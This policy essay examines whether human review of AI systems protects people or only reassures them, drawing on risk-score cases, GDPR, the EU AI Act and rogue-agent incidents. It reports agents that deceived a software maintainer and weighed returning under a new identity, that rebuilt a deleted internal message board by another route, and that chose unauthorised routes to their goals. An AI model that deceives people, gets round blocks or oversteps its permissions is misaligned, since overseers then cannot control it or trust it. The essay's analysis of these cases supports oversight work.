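Some observers think talk of goals and rogue agents misdescribes these events. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, compares the agents' behavior to the shortcuts machine-learning systems have long taken. Developers built these agents to find security flaws, and testers gave them a permissive environment. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell says. Moody (2026), a writer for the technology site Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

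This view has good support. AISI itself attributes the behaviour partly to how it designed its test. *Gram* attributes many of the Gemini models' lapses to "overeagerness", which led them to role-play too much and pursue their task too hard. Neither explanation requires a hidden plan. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes but all involved a lack of monitoring.

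Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, replies in the same article that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. Hobbhahn argues that the developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this and still can't. Hobbhahn also says that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

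The two sides disagree more about what to call the behavior than about what happened. A reviewer can check whether an agent keeps trying different routes to the same result without deciding whether the agent wants anything. One way to check is to block a route and see whether the agent tries another. OpenAI blocked a route after some of its agents had used an internal system as a message board for sharing information. The company deleted the board and rebuilt the system, and the agents recreated the board by another method.

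Persistence of this kind makes a reviewer's job harder. When a bail judge rejects a recommendation, the formula doesn't produce a new one for the same hearing. If an agent responds to each refusal with a different attempt, and a reviewer catches 90% of attempts independently, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The true figure may be lower, because a refusal can also make the reviewer more wary. In the AISI incident, the agent considered returning under a new identity after the challenge. If it had, the maintainer would not have known to be wary of it.

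The best evidence for human review is that the maintainer did refuse. AISI searched the records of all 122 runs, so its knowledge of this case did not depend on somebody catching the agent. A member of the public was also suspicious of the agent's code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. One refusal is also weak evidence of the catch rate, since even a reviewer who stops only 30% of such attempts has a 30% chance of stopping any given one.

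The maintainer did much better than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. Part of the reason may be that maintainers of public projects receive changes from strangers, whom they have good reason to distrust, while developers who review their own agent's work usually assume that the agent is trying to help.

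## Whether human review gives false reassurance about frontier AI

Weak review can do harm even when it stops some bad outputs, because people may take more risks if they believe someone is checking. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions an agent takes is dangerous. A company without reviewers lets the agent take 2,000 actions a week, so about two dangerous ones get through. The company then hires reviewers, assumes they will catch 80% of dangerous actions, and lets the agent take 10,000 a week. It expects about two to get through, as before. If the reviewers catch only 20%, they stop about two dangerous actions a week and let about eight through, four times as many as before the company hired them.

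### Green's argument

Green believes that governments have made a similar mistake. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise a person's discretion to depart from the output, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these requirements gives reliable protection:

1. People can't do the checking. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything, and people with real discretion tend to override badly. The policies that ask for meaningful review don't define it, and the measures they suggest, such as explanations, have mostly failed to improve decisions in experiments.
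2. Requiring review makes flawed systems look acceptable. Officials and the public worry less about a system's mistakes if they think a person will catch them.
3. The requirement moves blame to frontline staff. The agency that chose the system and the company that sold it can fault the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers. When critics objected, the service called it just a "second opinion" for its staff to review.

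Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the tool might be inaccurate or biased, and that relying on it might violate defendants' right to due process. The court still let judges consider the score in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and the score came with a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

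Green objects that a warning does not make a score more accurate, and that judges often make decisions worse when they use their discretion, as most did in the mid-Atlantic bail court. Green also finds the ruling circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that is acceptable only when it changes nothing. This goes a little too far, because a judge could let a score change the outcome of close cases without letting it determine the rest. But the court's reason for upholding this sentence would not justify a sentence that the score had changed.

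*Loomis* is good evidence that a court cited judges' discretion as a reason to accept a risk tool. It is weaker evidence that the promise of human review led to the tool's use, since the court might have accepted COMPAS anyway. That promise can also be justified. Allegheny County defended its child-welfare tool by pointing to its screeners' willingness to use their discretion, and those screeners overrode many scores that a software fault had corrupted.

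### Which steps hold for frontier AI

Green argues that people can't check algorithms partly because judging a prediction is harder than making one. This may be true of a bail forecast, but it is false of a formal proof or a program with good tests, so the argument fails for some uses of frontier AI. It is much more plausible when people approve commands one after another, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous one.

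The difference affects what an organisation should do about a system that often makes mistakes. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm to work without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. But a coding agent whose programs fail half the time can still be worth using if tests reliably expose the failures before anyone depends on the code.

The argument about false reassurance may apply more strongly to AI agents than to risk scores. A company that requires human approval for every action an agent takes could end up with a record that a named person approved each of 10,000 commands. An auditor would see the same record whether or not that person had read them. Nobody has measured how often companies give agents more freedom because of such records, so this danger is plausible but not established.

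Green adds that even perfect reviewers could not make every use of an algorithm acceptable. If a government used frontier AI to track its political opponents, a reviewer who caught all the AI's errors would only make the tracking more effective.

### Blame for the nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

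Green describes a case that fits the idea well, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies that produced the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed, although the chief had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time.

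The officers investigated badly, but the main mistake was someone else's decision to use the software. Better officers could not have made such a system reliable on their own. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. If officers rejected 90% of the wrong matches and none of the right ones, about ten wrong matches and four right ones would remain, so they would still be pursuing the wrong person about 70% of the time.

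A developer who approves a destructive command has more control than those officers. Developers often choose the agent, decide what it can access and can stop using it, so they deserve some of the blame, but they did not train the model. If most testers miss a dangerous command, missing one is poor evidence that a developer was unusually careless. An employee whose manager requires them to use an agent and answer its prompts all day is much closer to a moral crumple zone.

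Removing the reviewer would not by itself put the blame in the right place. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes human oversight partly as a way to make someone answerable, because an AI system cannot be legally liable. That someone need not be the reviewer, since the company that sold the system or the organisation that chose it can also be answerable. The EDPS warns against using a human's presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

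### People who are harmed without a hearing

A judge or benefits officer decides a known person's case under laws that limit what the official may consider, and that person can often appeal. But the person reviewing an AI agent's actions is often its user, and the people harmed by a bad action may never have heard of the agent.

| Reviewer | Who may suffer from a bad output | What that person can do |
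|---|---|---|
| Judge who hears a risk score | A defendant who is wrongly jailed | Appeal against the decision |
| Bank employee who sees a credit score | An applicant who is wrongly refused | Complain or contest the refusal, depending on the law |
| Developer with a personal project | The developer | Reject the action, or try to undo it |
| Developer who works on a company's live systems | Customers and other strangers | Usually complain or sue after the harm |

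Developers who might lose their own files have a good reason to check commands carefully. They have less reason when a command could expose customers' bank details, because skipping the check saves the developer two minutes and the customers bear much of the loss. Fear of blame may make a bail judge too cautious, but a developer may not be cautious enough when the harm falls on strangers.

Appeals also give an institution information about its errors, though the Cigna and Robodebt cases show that appeals can miss many of them. Appeals would be hard to adapt to AI agents because an appeal needs a decision about a particular person. An agent that deletes a company's backups has not decided anything about the customers whose records are in them. Prompt notice, a reliable log of what the agent did, and compensation would help those customers more than a right to appeal.

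### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

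This wording seems to invite token review, because adding a person could take a decision outside the article. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) partly closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

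The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank generally would not have known how the score was calculated.

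An earlier automated step can therefore count as the decision even when a person acts at the end of the process. But the ruling depends on how lenders use the score, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took its account of that use from the German court. A high rate of agreement between lenders and the score would not always prove that lenders rely on it. The judge in Dane County usually agreed with the risk tool even without seeing its recommendation, and a lender might refuse most people with low scores because it had noticed the same unpaid debts that lowered their scores.

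The same reasoning could cover a frontier model. Suppose a bank has a model read each loan application and write three pages of advice, and an employee makes the final decision. If the employee refuses nearly every applicant the model advises against, and does so because of that advice, the advice may count as the decision, even if it is well argued. This extends the judgment, which concerned a score that one company passed to another. The EDPS gives similar guidance, though not as a legal interpretation. It says an organisation should presume that a process is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

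Article 22 offers much less protection against a coding agent's mistakes. For example, a command that deletes a database is hard to call a decision about any particular person, even though it can harm thousands of people.

### Duties that do not apply yet

The EU's AI Act deals with human review more directly. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

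As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists. The date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. The listed uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Their original deadline was August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason.

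Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the research that Green cites found that this bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. If a provider could meet the duty by displaying a warning, the duty would offer much the same reassurance as the written warnings required in *Loomis*. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading, and the unfinished standards may yet require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

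For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate, so it might not cover a case like Detroit's.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act does not define agents and regulates systems largely by what they are for. The paper classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. For an agent that writes and deploys code, it lists only transparency rules and, if the code goes into certain products, the EU's cybersecurity law. The task on which Anthropic's testers did so badly therefore appears to fall mostly outside Article 14.

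Even when the article covers an agent, a stop button may not be enough. The law requires the system to halt "in a safe state", but an agent stopped halfway through merging customer records could leave the database unusable. Someone would also need a way to undo the merges. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may lead agents to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

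### California's two categories

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's 2025 paper associates older automated decision systems with common, concrete harms, such as discrimination in hiring. It describes the risks of newer frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, but possibly catastrophic. That description soon became outdated, since an agent tried to trick a real software maintainer in AISI's test in 2026.

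The distinction makes sense for choosing remedies. The paper describes a 2025 bill, AB 1018, that would let people affected by decision systems opt out, correct their data and appeal, and would provide for independent audits. A right to correct one's data helps someone with a wrong credit score, but it would not stop an agent from helping a criminal attack a power grid.

The category of "decision system" does not sort AI models well, because the same model can fit it in one use and not in another. California law defines a decision system partly by its simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and partly by its use to assist or replace human discretion in ways that materially affect people. A frontier model fits this definition when it ranks job applicants, but probably not when it rewrites the company's payroll software. The evidence on risk scores is likely to be more relevant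 to the ranking than to the software, so rules about human review should depend on the use as well as on the model.

### A developer that tested its reviewers

Green wants governments to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would publish a report showing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can actually oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, ideally with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would also plan how to monitor it after adoption. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

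Anthropic did part of this voluntarily. It measured how often people stopped a dangerous command, published the poor result, and made an automated check the default instead of human approval. This is a partial counterexample to Green's argument, because Anthropic could have kept pointing to its users' approvals but instead showed that they offered little protection.

However, users had relied on permission prompts before Anthropic published evidence of how poorly they worked, which is the reverse of the order Green recommends. No outside body had to approve the replacement. The study also did not measure how well people review the high-stakes changes that Anthropic still asks them to check.

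Green's process would also need changes for frontier AI. A city council can examine a fixed bail formula once, but a frontier model can do thousands of tasks and its developer may replace it within months, so evidence about one version can go out of date. A council could instead approve a list of permitted tasks and a minimum catch rate, and require a new test with seeded errors whenever the model changes. Private companies don't answer to a council, so a regulator would have to take on that role.

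### Automated checks can reassure falsely too

Replacing people with an automated check could recreate the problem. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a tool that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, and officials never overrode the tool, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

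A tool can have high accuracy and still fail like this. If one day in ten is unsafe, a tool that misses 64% of the unsafe days and never raises a false alarm is still right on about 94% of days. Toronto's tool had an impressive accuracy figure and officials could override it, but people still swam when the water was unsafe.

Auto mode could falsely reassure people in the same way. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as people did. If users then let agents take eight times as many equally risky actions, about as many dangerous actions would get through as before. A smaller increase would cancel the benefit if the classifier did worse in real work than in the test.

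Developers can test an automated check more easily than they can test people. They can run it on thousands of harmful and harmless commands before release, measure how many of each it blocks, and repeat the test after every update. It also doesn't tire. But every user depends on the same classifier, so a kind of command it misses may get through at thousands of companies, whereas human reviewers are more likely to differ in what they miss.

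Users could still be blamed after an accident for leaving the agent alone. That blame would be harder to justify if the developer published how often its automated check fails, broken down by type of error. Users would also have a better basis for deciding what an agent may do unattended. For high-risk uses in the EU, an automated check could not simply replace people, even if it caught far more errors than they do, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system.
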